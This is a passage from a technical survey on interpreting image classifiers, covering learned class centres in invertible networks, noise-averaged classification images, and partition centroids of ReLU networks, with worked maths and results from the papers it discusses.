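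For CIFAR-10, Sapkota and Bhattarai used the shared design with 100 available regions. The classifier got 84.23% of test images right with hard assignments, against 86.02% for the best ordinary network in the comparison. Only 18 of the 100 regions contained any test images, and 11 of those contained 9,750 of the 10,000 images. The table gives the regions for three of the ten classes.

| Class of the region | Test images in it | Share with that label |
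|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 974 | 93.53% |
| Automobile | 3 | 100% |
| Bird | 424 | 86.56% |
| Bird | 412 | 82.77% |
| Bird | 59 | 83.05% |
| Cat | 937 | 69.80% |
| Cat | 67 | 40.30% |

Most classes have one dominant region, while birds have two of similar size. Predictions in the small cat region are wrong more often than right. If the region's centre had looked like a clear picture of a cat, the image would have hidden this, which is a good reason to print a region's size and accuracy next to any image of its centre.

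Sapkota and Bhattarai found none of the centres interpretable, although each centre belongs to its own region. They compared the centres to adversarial examples, inputs that a network labels confidently for no reason a person can see. To give the reader something recognisable, they also display the medoid of the images in each region and the image nearest to the centre, measuring distance both in pixels and in latent space.

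A centre can look like noise because training only requires each photograph to lie closer to a centre of the right class than to centres of other classes. Training doesn't constrain the pixels at the centre itself, and nearly every point in a 3,072-dimensional region looks like static.

### Training that models the images

A different training method gives the network a reason to care about more than the boundaries. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, describe FlowGMM, an invertible classifier that learns how probable each image is within its class. In latent space, class k has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_k and the same spread of 1 in every direction. Training raises the log-probability of each labelled image:

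log p(x | k) = −½‖h(x) − μ_k‖² + log |det J_h(x)| + constant

The first term pulls the image towards the centre of its class. In the second term, J_h is the Jacobian of h, and its determinant measures how much h stretches volume near x. This term stops the network from squeezing the whole class onto μ_k. For example, if the input is a single pixel whose brightness has standard deviation 0.2, and the network only multiplies it by a, the average score is −½a²(0.04) + log a plus a constant. The score is highest at a = 5, where the latent values have a standard deviation of 1.

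*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) uses the same latent arrangement, with one Gaussian for each class. As with spherical Gaussians of pixels, if the classes are equally common, the best guess is the class with the nearest mean, so the classes again divide the latent space into Voronoi cells.

Strictly speaking, FlowGMM doesn't learn its centres. Izmailov and colleagues drew each μ_k at random before training and kept it fixed, so training changes only the network that maps images to it. They also tried starting each μ_k at the average latent position of the labelled images in its class, which sped up training but made the final model worse.

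Trained with all the labels, FlowGMM reached 99.63% accuracy on MNIST, and running it backwards from the ten means produced ten recognisable digits. It reached 88.44% on CIFAR-10, but the paper shows no inverted means for that dataset.

The MNIST result is surprising because the class centres lie in almost empty space. A point drawn from a Gaussian in D dimensions has an expected squared distance of D from the mean. For D = 784 that is a distance of about 28, with very little variation, so a class that fits its Gaussian well forms a thin shell around μ_k. Izmailov and colleagues show that the expected squared distance to the mean of another class is 3D, or a distance of about 48. The inverted mean is therefore not a typical 3 in the model's representation. It need not be the most probable 3 either, since the stretching term also affects an image's probability. The readable digit shows that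 the network behaves smoothly enough between the images on the shell to produce a plausible digit at the centre.

A recognisable centre is also a poor guide to what else its region contains. When Izmailov and colleagues trained FlowGMM on Fashion-MNIST and then gave it MNIST digits, the model assigned about 75% of the digits to the Gaussian for sandals, often with a higher probability than it gave real sandals. Sandal images have the largest share of blank pixels in Fashion-MNIST, and digits are mostly blank too. For the same reason, the model trained on MNIST assigned a completely blank image to the class 1.

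### Distributions in place of points

Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, object to displaying a prototype as a single point. If a model presents one picture of a blue jay as its prototype, a viewer can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the texture of the feathers matters. Their model, ProtoFlow, gives each class several Gaussians, usually ten, in the latent space of an invertible network and learns their means and spreads. To display a prototype, one draws many latent points from its Gaussian and maps them back to images. The prototype consists of the features that stay constant across these images. ProtoFlow reached 99.36% accuracy on MNIST and 91.54% on CIFAR-10.

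Many of these prototypes hardly affect the classification. Carmichael and colleagues removed 78% of them from the CIFAR-10 model, and its accuracy fell only to 91.13%. A gallery of all the learned centres would mostly show ones that could be removed with little effect on accuracy, as with the 82 regions that contained no test images.

Their most relevant experiment compares ProtoFlow trained on CIFAR-10 with and without consistency regularisation, keeping all other settings the same. This term in the training objective penalises the network for giving different classes to two slightly altered versions of the same image. With it, the inverted means looked clearer, but images sampled from the surrounding Gaussians were mostly noise. Without it, the means were blurry and uninformative, but the samples looked like real members of their classes.

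Carmichael and colleagues then measured the distance from each image to its nearest prototype mean and found that images were much closer to the means in the version without the extra term. They suggest that this version produces better samples because its Gaussians cover regions where real images lie. They conclude that a single point can badly mislead, because anyone who saw only the means would have picked the wrong version as the one with meaningful prototypes.

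### Is it the training or the dataset?

FlowGMM's means looked like digits when mapped back to pixels, whereas Sapkota and Bhattarai's CIFAR-10 centres looked like noise. This may be because FlowGMM learned by maximising likelihood (the probability it gives to the training images), or because digits are simpler than photographs. The two cases differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right, though the other results help a little.

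| Model | Dataset | Likelihood in the training? | Picture at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-vs-all cones | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | No | Offered as an aid to interpretation |
| 100 shared regions | CIFAR-10 | No | Noise |
| FlowGMM | MNIST | Yes | Recognisable digits |
| ProtoFlow without the consistency term | CIFAR-10 | Yes | Blurry, uninformative |
| ProtoFlow with the consistency term | CIFAR-10 | Yes | Clearer |

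Neither model in the first two rows used likelihood, yet Sapkota and Bhattarai considered only the CIFAR-10 centres uninterpretable, which suggests that the dataset matters. However, the models also differ in architecture and number of centres. The last two rows use the same dataset, so the training objective must matter too, though the part of it that changed was the consistency term. The fourth row shows that likelihood does not guarantee a readable centre for photographs. Carmichael and colleagues report a similar result from a master's thesis by Peters (2022), who extracted prototype points from a generative invertible network, found that they looked like noise, and showed the nearest real images instead.

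Carmichael and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with and without the likelihood term, but for only 11 epochs (passes through the data). Without any auxiliary terms, accuracy was 69.72% and the model needed 34.17 bits per pixel value to encode an image. Adding only the likelihood term lowered accuracy to 61.70% but improved the encoding to 6.62 bits. They report no pictures of the centres from these runs. Such pictures would not have shown what happens without likelihood training, because every run started from a network already trained by likelihood on another large set of photographs.

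A proper test would train one invertible architecture on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, each with and without likelihood training, and invert the centres of all four models. Until someone does this, we can conclude at most that likelihood training is not enough to make the centres of photographic classes readable and may not be necessary for digits.

### A learned centre is not an average

Even when a learned centre is readable, it can lie far from the mean of its class. Suppose class B fills a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and class A fills three quarters of a ring around that disc, between radius 2.5 and radius 3.5. The missing quarter is on the left, so the ring runs from −135° to 135°, where 0° points right.

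The mean of a thin arc of radius R that extends an angle α to each side of its midpoint lies R sin α / α from the circle's centre. With R = 3 and α = 135°, or 2.356 radians, this is 3 × 0.707 / 2.356 = 0.90, and the thickness of the ring adds only 0.01. The mean of class A is therefore at about (0.9, 0), inside the disc of class B. A nearest-centroid classifier would put its boundary at x₁ = 0.45 and misclassify about 22% of the disc and 40% of the ring.

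An invertible network can straighten the ring instead. Let r be the distance of a point from (0, 0) and θ its angle, and define the latent coordinates

u = (r − 3) / 0.5 and v = θ / 135°

These turn the ring into a square in which u and v both run from −1 to 1. The ring is in one piece and has no hole, so this map can be extended continuously and invertibly to the whole plane, with the disc mapped outside the square. The centre of the square, u = v = 0, corresponds to r = 3 and θ = 0°, the point (3, 0). This point lies in the middle of the ring's band, more than 2 units from the class mean, and the classifier correctly assigns it to class A.

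This would not work with a complete ring, because no continuous invertible map turns a ring into a solid shape. Izmailov and colleagues met this limit when they tried FlowGMM on two circles, one inside the other. The model learned a reasonable boundary but could not fit the data perfectly. Splitting the outer class into several regions would solve the problem, for instance three arcs, each with its own centre. Two arcs would not be enough, because two convex cells cannot surround a third.

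### The same region with a different centre

The point (3, 0) looks like a natural choice, but the decisions of the classifier do not require it. Let c be the centre of a convex latent cell, and let a be any other point in its interior. Every point z in the cell lies on a straight segment from a to some point b on the cell's boundary, so it can be written as z = (1 − t)a + tb, with t between 0 and 1. Now define

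φ(z) = (1 − t)c + tb

This map φ moves a to c, shifts the rest of the cell's interior with it, and leaves every point on the boundary or outside the cell fixed. Since φ is continuous and invertible, applying h and then φ amounts to another invertible network.

The new network assigns the same inputs to the cell as the old one did, but running it backwards from c leads first to a and then to the image h⁻¹(a). Since a could be any interior point of the cell, for every interior point of the region there is an invertible network that makes the same decisions and has its centre there. In the ring example, a = (0, 0.8) moves the centre from (3, 0) to the point at 108°, about (−0.93, 2.85), close to one end of the ring. The same construction works separately in each cell of a Voronoi diagram, so one could choose all ten pictures of a ten-class model independently without changing any classification.

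The distance from each image to the centre does change, and the classifier's confidence changes with it. A one-vs-all centre is by construction the input with the highest score, so the picture gives some information about the scores, but it cannot be worked out from the region. A particular architecture may be able to represent some of these maps only approximately, and training probably favours the gentler ones.

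Likelihood narrows the choice further but does not remove it. With one pixel, a perfect fit has to send the median of a class to the middle of its Gaussian, which determines the picture. But in FlowGMM with ten classes and 784 latent coordinates, the class probabilities depend only on a latent point's position along the nine directions that separate the ten means. A network could transform the coordinates along the other 775 directions in a way that preserves their Gaussian distribution. This would change the image at each centre without altering the probability of any image.

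One can measure how much freedom remains in practice by training the same model from several random starts and comparing the centres. Sapkota and Bhattarai trained their CIFAR-10 classifier from three random starts, with hard-assignment accuracies of 83.17%, 83.38% and 84.23%, but they show the centres only for the last.

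## The average input that a classifier assigns to a class

For a fixed reference distribution q, classifiers with identical regions have identical region means, whereas a learned centre can move without changing any decision. Identical region means do not imply identical regions, and how far this implication fails depends on q.

### Test images sorted by predicted label

The most natural choice for q is the test set. One runs the classifier on every test image, sorts the images into piles by the label it returns, and averages each pile. If a share ε of the pile for class k consists of images with other labels, the average is

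r_k = (1 − ε) a_k + ε b_k

where a_k is the mean of the correctly assigned images in the pile and b_k is the mean of the wrong ones.

When a classifier is accurate, b_k has little effect on the region mean. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin trained two classifiers on MNIST. A convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, reached 99.2% test accuracy. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its scores into probabilities, reached 92.46%. Averaged over the classes, ε is therefore about 0.8% for the CNN and 7.5% for logistic regression. At a pixel where a_k is 200 and b_k is 100, the region mean is 199.2 for the CNN and 192.5 for logistic regression. (The a_k also differ a little, because each classifier misses different images of the class.) Although logistic regression makes nine times as many errors, a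 difference of 7 grey levels out of 256 is hard to see, so both region means would look like the class mean.

Two classifiers that agree on every test image have the same region means under this q, even if they treat other inputs differently. For example, one could be a well-trained network and the other a table that lists the test images with their labels and returns "8" for anything else. Displaying b_k alone would give more information about the classifier, but the CNN makes only about 80 errors on the 10,000 test digits, or about eight per class.

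### Classification images

Random noise contains no digits, so any digit-like structure in an average of noise images must come from how the classifier sorted them. Psychophysicists, who study how perception depends on physical stimuli, have long used this idea to study people. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* traces the method to a question about hearing, although researchers have mostly applied it to vision. In one early experiment, Ahumada used it to study how people judge whether two line segments are aligned.

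On each trial, the observer sees one of two signals under fresh noise and says which one it was. The experimenter then sets the signals aside and sorts the noise patterns into four piles, by the signal shown and the response given. If n̄₁₂ is the average noise on trials where the observer saw signal 1 and responded 2, the classification image is

c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁)

On some trials, the noise happens to be bright where signal 2 is bright, which makes the observer more likely to respond 2. At pixels that do not affect the response, the noise averages out over many trials, so the pixels that remain visible in c are the ones that influenced the observer's responses.

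The signal can be left out, and the average noise pattern for a response is then the region mean r_k, with noise as the reference distribution. People can do only a limited number of trials, but Borji and Lin classified a million noise images of 32 by 32 pixels in about two minutes on one graphics processor.

### Ten averages of static

Borji and Lin gave their MNIST classifiers white noise, in which every pixel varies independently, and averaged the images assigned to each digit. They state in the text that they used one million images, but the counts printed with the pictures add up to ten million for each classifier.

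| Digit | Noise images assigned by the CNN | Noise images assigned by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,872 | 1,224,753 |
| 1 | 326 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 605,723 | 2,285,769 |
| 3 | 213,157 | 474,457 |
| 4 | 7,817 | 456 |
| 5 | 5,779 | 275,214 |
| 6 | 2,856 | 5,601,765 |
| 7 | 1,700 | 130,748 |
| 8 | 9,151,544 | 5,139 |
| 9 | 7,226 | 32 |

Borji and Lin found it very easy to recognise the digits 0 to 7 in the CNN's averages. Weighting each noise image by the network's confidence, or keeping only the confident cases, made no significant difference. When they ran the CNN on its ten averages, it classified nine correctly and mistook the average for 8 for a 2.

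The CNN put 91.5% of the noise in class 8. Borji and Lin suggest that this is because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. Logistic regression counts against that explanation, since it learned from the same digits and put only 0.05% of the noise in class 8 and 56% in class 6. Borji and Lin also tested a fully connected network and a recurrent one. One put 86% of the noise in class 8, the other put 73% in class 3, and neither put any in class 1. Training on digits evidently places almost no constraint on how a classifier labels noise.

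Only the CNN's averages looked like digits. Borji and Lin take this as a hint that CNNs extract features the way human vision does. A more modest explanation is that a CNN applies the same filters across the whole image, which tends to make its response vary smoothly between neighbouring pixels, and smooth images are easier to read.

Readability was also a poor guide to how much information the pictures contain. Borji and Lin used each set of ten pictures as a classifier, assigning each test digit to the class whose picture had the largest dot product with it.

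| Pictures used as templates | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| CNN's noise averages (0 to 7 easy to read) | 25.8% |
| Logistic regression's noise averages (not digit-like) | 47.6% |
| Class means | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's weights | 83.8% |

The unreadable averages were more accurate than the readable ones by more than 20 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the noise averages of a CNN looked nothing like the classes, yet they classified 23.71% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 28.69% for class means. Borji and Lin suspect that the CIFAR-10 averages are unreadable because objects in the photographs are not aligned the way digits and garments are.

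### What an average of noise measures

For Gaussian noise, a short calculation shows what the region mean depends on. Suppose that every pixel has mean 0 (measured from mid-grey) and standard deviation σ, independently of the others. Let p_k(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to class k, and P_k = E[p_k(x)] its average over all noise images. Weighting each image by p_k(x), the region mean is

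r_k = E[x p_k(x)] / P_k

With a single pixel, the Gaussian density ρ has the slope ρ′(x) = −xρ(x)/σ², so xρ(x) equals −σ²ρ′(x). Integration by parts then moves the derivative from ρ to p_k:

E[x p_k(x)] = −σ² ∫ p_k(x) ρ′(x) dx = σ² ∫ p_k′(x) ρ(x) dx = σ² E[p_k′(x)]

This is Stein's lemma. The same step works for each pixel of a larger image, which gives

r_k = σ² E[∇p_k(x)] / P_k

The average noise image is therefore a map of sensitivity, in which a pixel is bright if brightening it raises the probability of class k on average over noise images. Partition centroids are also built from gradients, but each describes a single linear piece of the network, whereas r_k averages over the whole noise distribution.

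In the limiting case of hard decisions, p_k jumps from 0 to 1 at the region's boundary. The gradient is then zero except on the boundary, and each piece of the boundary contributes a vector perpendicular to it, pointing into the region and weighted by the density of noise there.

For two classes separated by a flat boundary, all the arrows point the same way, so the noise average has the same direction as the classifier's weights. The class mean need not have that direction, even for a linear classifier. With ten classes, the region of class k has a separate boundary with each other class j, and the arrow there points in the direction w_k − w_j, where w_k and w_j are the weights of the two classes. The noise average mixes these differences according to how much noise lies near each boundary. This is one reason logistic regression's noise averages classified digits much less accurately than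 its weights did.

### A faint signal in a long vector

A half-space shows how faint the signal is. Let class A contain every image with w·x > 0, where w has length 1. Half of the noise images fall in this region. Their components along w follow the positive half of a Gaussian distribution, whose mean is √(2/π) σ, or about 0.8σ. They average zero in every direction perpendicular to w, so the region mean is about 0.8σ times w.

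A typical noise image of 784 pixels has a length of about 28σ, or 35 times that of the region mean. No single noise image in the region looks like the average. The average is visible only when its contrast is stretched, and the published picture shows only the stretched version.

Sampling error can easily exceed such a small quantity. Averaging n independent noise images leaves a random error of length about 28σ/√n. With 100,000 images in the region, this is 0.09σ, so the measured average points about 6° away from w. With 1,000 images the error is 0.89σ, longer than the signal, and the angle grows to about 48°.

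Neuroscientists face the same problem when they study single neurons. They show an animal random stimuli and average those that came just before the neuron fired a spike, a brief electrical discharge. In *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, Paninski derived exact rates of convergence for this average. *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, by Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, reports that the angular error shrinks in proportion to √(d/N), where d is the number of stimulus dimensions and N is the number of spikes. For a classifier, d is the number of input coordinates and N is the number of noise images assigned to the class. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so it needs about four times as many noise images as an MNIST digit for the same angular error, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 192 times as many as the digit.

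The share of noise that a region captures also limits how long its mean can be. Among all regions that capture the same share of Gaussian noise, a half-space has the longest mean, because it collects the noise images that extend furthest in one direction. The limit is higher for rare classes. If Borji and Lin's noise was Gaussian, the limits for the CNN are 4.2σ for class 1, with 326 noise images, and 0.17σ for class 8, with more than nine million. The sampling errors are about 1.6σ and 0.01σ. A few hundred images can therefore be enough to produce a visible 1 if the CNN's region for that digit is close to a half-space. Logistic regression's picture of a 9 averages only 32 images. Its sampling error is about 5σ and its signal cannot exceed 4.7σ, so at least half of the picture is probably leftover noise. This may be another reason for the low accuracy of logistic regression's noise averages.

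Borji and Lin report that the averages start to look like digits with only 10,000 noise images, illustrating this with 0, 1 and 2. At the frequencies in the table, the CNN would assign about four of 10,000 noise images to class 0 and most likely none to class 1. The 10,000 must be a different count or come from a different run.

The odd result for 8 arises because the average for that class is close to plain grey, and the CNN apparently assigns that grey image to class 2. The region means, weighted by their shares of the noise, must add up to the mean of all the noise, which is zero here. Since 91.5% of the noise falls in class 8, its average is the negative of the pooled average for the other nine digits, at about 9% of the strength. Unless Borji and Lin rescaled the average before giving it to the CNN, its assignment to class 2 also proves that the region of class 8 is not convex, since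 a convex region would contain the average of its own members.

### Regions that average to grey

Suppose that a network recognises a 3 equally well in white on black and in black on white, so that for every image in its region for class 3, the negative is also in the region. An image and its negative average to mid-grey, so if the noise is centred on mid-grey, the average of the noise images assigned to the class is plain grey. This is true even if the network is excellent at recognising 3s, and averaging more noise images will not make a 3 appear.

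A class that contains every two-pixel image with x₁x₂ > 0, as in the XOR arrangement, has a region mean of (0, 0). The covariance matrix of the noise images in the region still reveals the rule. Each pixel still has variance σ², but the covariance between them rises from 0 to 0.64σ². The variance is therefore 1.64σ² along (1, 1) and 0.36σ² along (1, −1). An analyst who compared these values with the original noise variance, σ², would see which combinations of pixels the classifier uses.

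Schwartz and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated neuron of a kind found in the visual cortex. It passes the stimulus through two linear filters, squares both results and adds them, so a stimulus and its negative have the same effect. The neuron received 50,000 random stimuli with 48 dimensions and produced 4,298 spikes. The average stimulus before a spike was close to zero and had no visible structure. The covariance matrix had two directions with much more variance than the rest, and these spanned the same plane as the two filters.

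The covariance method is guaranteed to work only for Gaussian noise, whereas the average points in the right direction for any spherically symmetric noise. Some directions will also have high variance by chance. To measure how high, Schwartz and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with the spikes shifted at random relative to the stimuli. For a classifier, one could shuffle the assigned labels. Borji and Lin mention the covariance method but leave it to future work.

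Another way to uncover hidden structure is to add noise to a signal and sort the trials by that signal. Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin, in *Visual noise reveals category representations*, asked whether people represent a category by one template or several. A white square appeared under noise in one of four positions, and the observer had to say whether it was in the top or the bottom row. An observer with a single template for "top" would compare the stimulus with a picture in which both top squares are lit, while an observer with two templates would compare it with the top-left and top-right squares separately.

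When all the trials are pooled, both observers' averages show two equally bright squares at the top. Sorting the noise by the square's true position distinguishes the observers. In simulations, the observer with two templates gave the square's true position about 2.5 times as much weight as the neighbouring position, while the observer with one template weighted both equally. Four people, who completed 4,000 trials each, had almost the same ratio as the two-template observer. The two simulated observers disagreed strongly on 135 of the trials, and people's responses matched the two-template observer's on 113 of them. To look for the same kind of difference in a network, one could add noise to 7s with and without a crossbar and average the noise separately for each.

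### Noise that already resembles the data

Most white noise images look unlike anything in the dataset, so Borji and Lin also generated noise from the training images. They described each MNIST digit as a sum of 960 Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of stripes with different widths, angles and positions. They found 250 combinations of wavelets that accounted for 96.1% of the variation between digits. Adding together random amounts of these combinations produces an image with digit-like strokes but no digit.

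The averages then looked more like their classes. Used as templates, they classified 35.5% of MNIST digits correctly instead of 25.8%, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell slightly, from 23.71% to 21.67%. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 41.21%. Borji and Lin also generated noise with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. They trained it so briefly that its output contained only faint traces of digits. About 100 such images were enough to compute the averages.

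Some of the improvement comes from the noise itself. If the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ and mean m, the result from Stein's lemma becomes

r_k = m + Σ E[∇p_k(x)] / P_k

so the picture is no longer the average gradient but that gradient multiplied by Σ. For the two-pixel LDA classifier with weights (1, −0.9), white noise produces an average in the direction of the weights. Noise with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9 produces one along (1, 0), so the second pixel vanishes from the picture although the classifier still relies on it. This is the step from filter to pattern that Haufe and colleagues described. One can undo this by multiplying the average by Σ⁻¹, provided that the noise varies in every direction.

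With structured noise, the average of even a tiny sample can look meaningful, because each image is assembled from components of real garments. Of the million structured noise images for Fashion-MNIST, the network classified 484,047 as bags and three as sandals, so the picture for sandals is an average of only three images. If the noise generator produced realistic garments, the procedure would again amount to averaging test images by predicted label, with the same weakness.

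Even with structured noise, a classifier may assign no images to some classes, which then have no average to display. Borji and Lin gave a million noise images based on CIFAR-10 to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet152 worked best, but it left 564 classes empty, and classifying the test photographs with its averages was 0.18% accurate, against 0.1% by chance. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each assigned all million images to a single class. The noise images measured 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks had been trained on images of 224 by 224, which may have worsened the results.

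### Does noise test the right part of the region?

Almost none of the noise images lie near a digit, so an average over them describes the classifier's boundary among noise images, and the boundary may run quite differently among real ones. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), a study of human observers, accepts part of this objection. White noise in pixels is extremely unlikely to produce a natural image, so the study drew noise in a space of features such as gradients and shapes, converted it back to images, and averaged the ones in which people believed they saw a given object.

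They nevertheless avoided real images, because adding noise to photographs may bias the result towards the photographs chosen. Studies of how people picture faces involve the same trade-off. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, experiments with pure noise typically needed thousands of trials per person. Placing the noise over a blurred face cut this to several hundred, but the resulting picture can be no clearer than the face underneath.

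The argument for using white noise is that it separates the classifier from the data. Borji and Lin tested this by drawing a small x in the top-left corner of half the 0s in the training set and relabelling those images as 1s. The trained CNN was almost perfect on clean test digits but classified every 0 with an x as a 1. Its noise averages had a strong spot at the position of the x. Averaging clean test digits by predicted label could not have revealed the x, because no clean digit has a mark there. Borji and Lin also computed the average gradient over the training images, which showed only a slight trace of the x.

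In this case, behaviour on noise carried over to digits. The connection is weaker for the digit shapes themselves. Borji and Lin blended test digits with the CNN's noise average for a target class, with 80% of the weight on the average. The CNN assigned 21% of the blends to the target class, against 10% by chance. When they used the class mean instead, the CNN chose the target class 99% of the time, although the class mean does not depend on the network. The comparison may put the noise averages at a disadvantage, because the result depends on the contrast at which they were blended.

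A classifier's behaviour on noise need not match its behaviour on digits. A classifier that used the CNN for anything resembling a digit and logistic regression for everything else would have the CNN's accuracy on the test set and logistic regression's noise averages, none of which look like digits. Adding varying amounts of noise to real digits tests some of the inputs between digits and pure noise. Borji and Lin did this with CNNs trained to separate two digits, 1 from 7 and 5 from 6, using about 10 million trials. The classification images became fainter as the share of noise rose, but even with pure noise they resembled those obtained from noisy digits. For these two networks, at least, the part of the decision boundary that noise images reach seems to have much the same orientation as the part near the digits.

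## Centroids computed from a network's linear pieces

A partition centroid, unlike an average of noise images, describes only one linear piece of a network. Its value as an explanation therefore depends partly on how much of a decision region that piece covers.

### Far more pieces than classes

The most common unit in such networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, w·x + b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a first-layer unit, the inputs where w·x + b = 0 form a flat surface in input space, and the unit is active on one side and off on the other. All inputs with the same pattern of active units across the network share one affine map from pixels to scores, meaning that each score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. These inputs form a polytope, a convex cell with flat sides.

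A layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. If the layer takes MNIST-sized images as input and no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others', every pattern occurs somewhere in the 784-dimensional space. The ten decision regions therefore consist of an enormous number of pieces. Balestriero and colleagues checked standard networks from the start of training to the end and never found two images in the same piece. In practice, a partition centroid therefore describes the network around a single image.

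### One layer as a power diagram

Take any set q of units in one layer and add up their weights and biases:

μ_q = Σ w_k and β_q = Σ b_k, summing over the units k in q

Then μ_q·x + β_q is the sum of w_k·x + b_k over the units in q. For a given x, this sum is largest when q contains every unit with a positive term and no unit with a negative one. The active units are those with positive terms, so the active set is the q that maximises μ_q·x + β_q.

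The expansion used for the nearest-centroid classifier turns this into a statement about distances:

‖x − μ_q‖² − (‖μ_q‖² + 2β_q) = ‖x‖² − 2(μ_q·x + β_q)

Since ‖x‖² does not depend on q, maximising μ_q·x + β_q is the same as minimising the left-hand side. The pieces are therefore the cells of a power diagram whose sites are the vectors μ_q. Balestriero and colleagues call the term in brackets on the left the radius of the cell, although it can be negative. Their formulas give it opposite signs in different places, so anyone using them needs to check whether the rule adds or subtracts it. If β_q were −½‖μ_q‖² for every q, all the radii would be zero and the diagram would be an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

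The radius allows a centroid to lie outside its own piece. One example is a single unit with weight 1 and bias −3, applied to one pixel, x. When the unit is off, μ = 0 and the radius is 0. When it is active, μ = 1 and the radius is 1 − 6 = −5. The rule compares x² with (x − 1)² + 5, which are equal at x = 3. The active piece is therefore every x greater than 3, but its centroid, 1, lies in the other piece.

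Doubling the weight and the bias, to 2 and −6, leaves the cut at 3 but moves the centroid to 2, so even the exact shape of a piece doesn't determine its centroid.

### Adding layers

Within one piece of the first layer, that layer computes an affine map Ax + b. The second layer has a power diagram of its own, in the space of the first layer's outputs. Substituting Ax + b into its score gives:

μ⁽²⁾·(Ax + b) + β⁽²⁾ = (Aᵀμ⁽²⁾)·x + (μ⁽²⁾·b + β⁽²⁾)

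The second layer's centroid in input space is therefore Aᵀμ⁽²⁾. The second layer divides each of the first layer's pieces in this way, using a different A for each, and later layers divide the resulting pieces further. Balestriero and colleagues call the final partition a power diagram subdivision.

Backpropagation also multiplies by Aᵀ at each layer when it computes gradients for training. The centroid is the gradient of the sum of all the outputs. Because that sum is a single number, one backward pass computes the centroid without computing the full Jacobian or listing the pieces.

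For a whole network, the centroids lose part of their geometric meaning. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, point out that the distance rule no longer recovers the pieces from the centroids and radii. For example, in a network that computes −max(0, x), the centroid and radius are both 0 for x below 0, and they are −1 and 1 for x above 0. At x = 2, the rule compares 2² = 4 with 3² − 1 = 8 and gives the piece for x below 0. It gives the wrong piece at every input except 0. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, Balestriero and colleagues found that centroids computed from more layers lay farther from their cells.

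### Features as directions among centroids

Walker and colleagues use these vectors to study what a network has learned. Under the Linear Centroids Hypothesis, the features a network uses, such as the presence of whiskers, are linear directions among its centroids. Many researchers assume that a network represents features as directions in the space of a layer's activations, the values the layer passes on, but an activation may contain information that later layers ignore. One can compute centroids for any part of the network, from one layer to a later one, and they depend on what that part does with its input.

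In a small demonstration, Walker and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in the plane lies inside a star. They computed the centroids at points along the star's edges. Before training, the centroids were arranged much like the points. During training, they gradually moved into straight lines.

The local centroid has been proposed as a saliency map for image classifiers, a picture of the pixels that matter for an output. It averages the centroids at many inputs close to one image, so it averages gradients under small noise added to that image. For ConvNeXt-L, a large network trained on ImageNet, the single centroid showed some outlines of the photographed object, and the local centroid showed them much more clearly. The outlines were clearer still in a version trained to resist adversarial examples, while untrained networks gave uninformative maps. The evidence is a set of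 example pictures, which cannot establish that the highlighted pixels determine the class.

### Colours that matter and colours that do not

The most direct test of the hypothesis used Fashion-MNIST. Walker and colleagues gave each garment one of ten colours and trained five networks at each of six levels of correlation between colour and label. Every network had three convolutional layers followed by a two-layer classifier. The researchers trained two linear probes (linear classifiers) to predict the colour at the point where the convolutional layers feed into the two-layer classifier. One probe used the activations there, and the other used the centroids of the two-layer classifier.

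The activation probe could recover the colour even when it was random and therefore useless for the task. The centroid probe's accuracy depended on how relevant the colour was. This result follows partly from how centroids are defined, because the Jacobian of the final layers cannot change with colour if those layers ignore it completely.

The other end of the scale, where colour and label are perfectly correlated, is harder to interpret because a probe can predict the colour by recognising the class, even if the network has learned only shapes. To rule this out, one could recolour the garments at random after training and check whether a probe can still predict the colour from the centroids.

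Walker and colleagues also tested two vision transformers, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images without labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations and on centroids from the last block of this kind in each model, using images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder describes each vector using a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in this case 8, 16, 32 or 64. Linear classifiers that used the centroid dictionary were more accurate on test images than those that used the activation dictionary, and more of the centroid dictionary's entries were active on those images. The centroid dictionary also gave higher accuracy on ten dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart.

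They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, to find the closest match in DINOv3 for each DINOv2 dictionary entry. Many entries learned from activations had a best match of only about 0.4, while those learned from centroids matched well. Better dictionaries are useful, but they are only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because a vector can be easier to summarise without identifying the features a network uses.

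Extracting centroids took slightly longer than extracting activations for the vision models (8.7 seconds against 7.8), but about five times as long for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model (2,329 seconds against 470). The main limits Walker and colleagues name are that they did not study the radii and that the local centroid needs testing on more architectures and more varied inputs.

### The same decisions with a different centroid

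If a partition centroid explains how a network classifies an image, it should not change when the classification stays the same everywhere. Suppose we add the same linear function v·x to every class score:

F′_k(x) = F_k(x) + v·x

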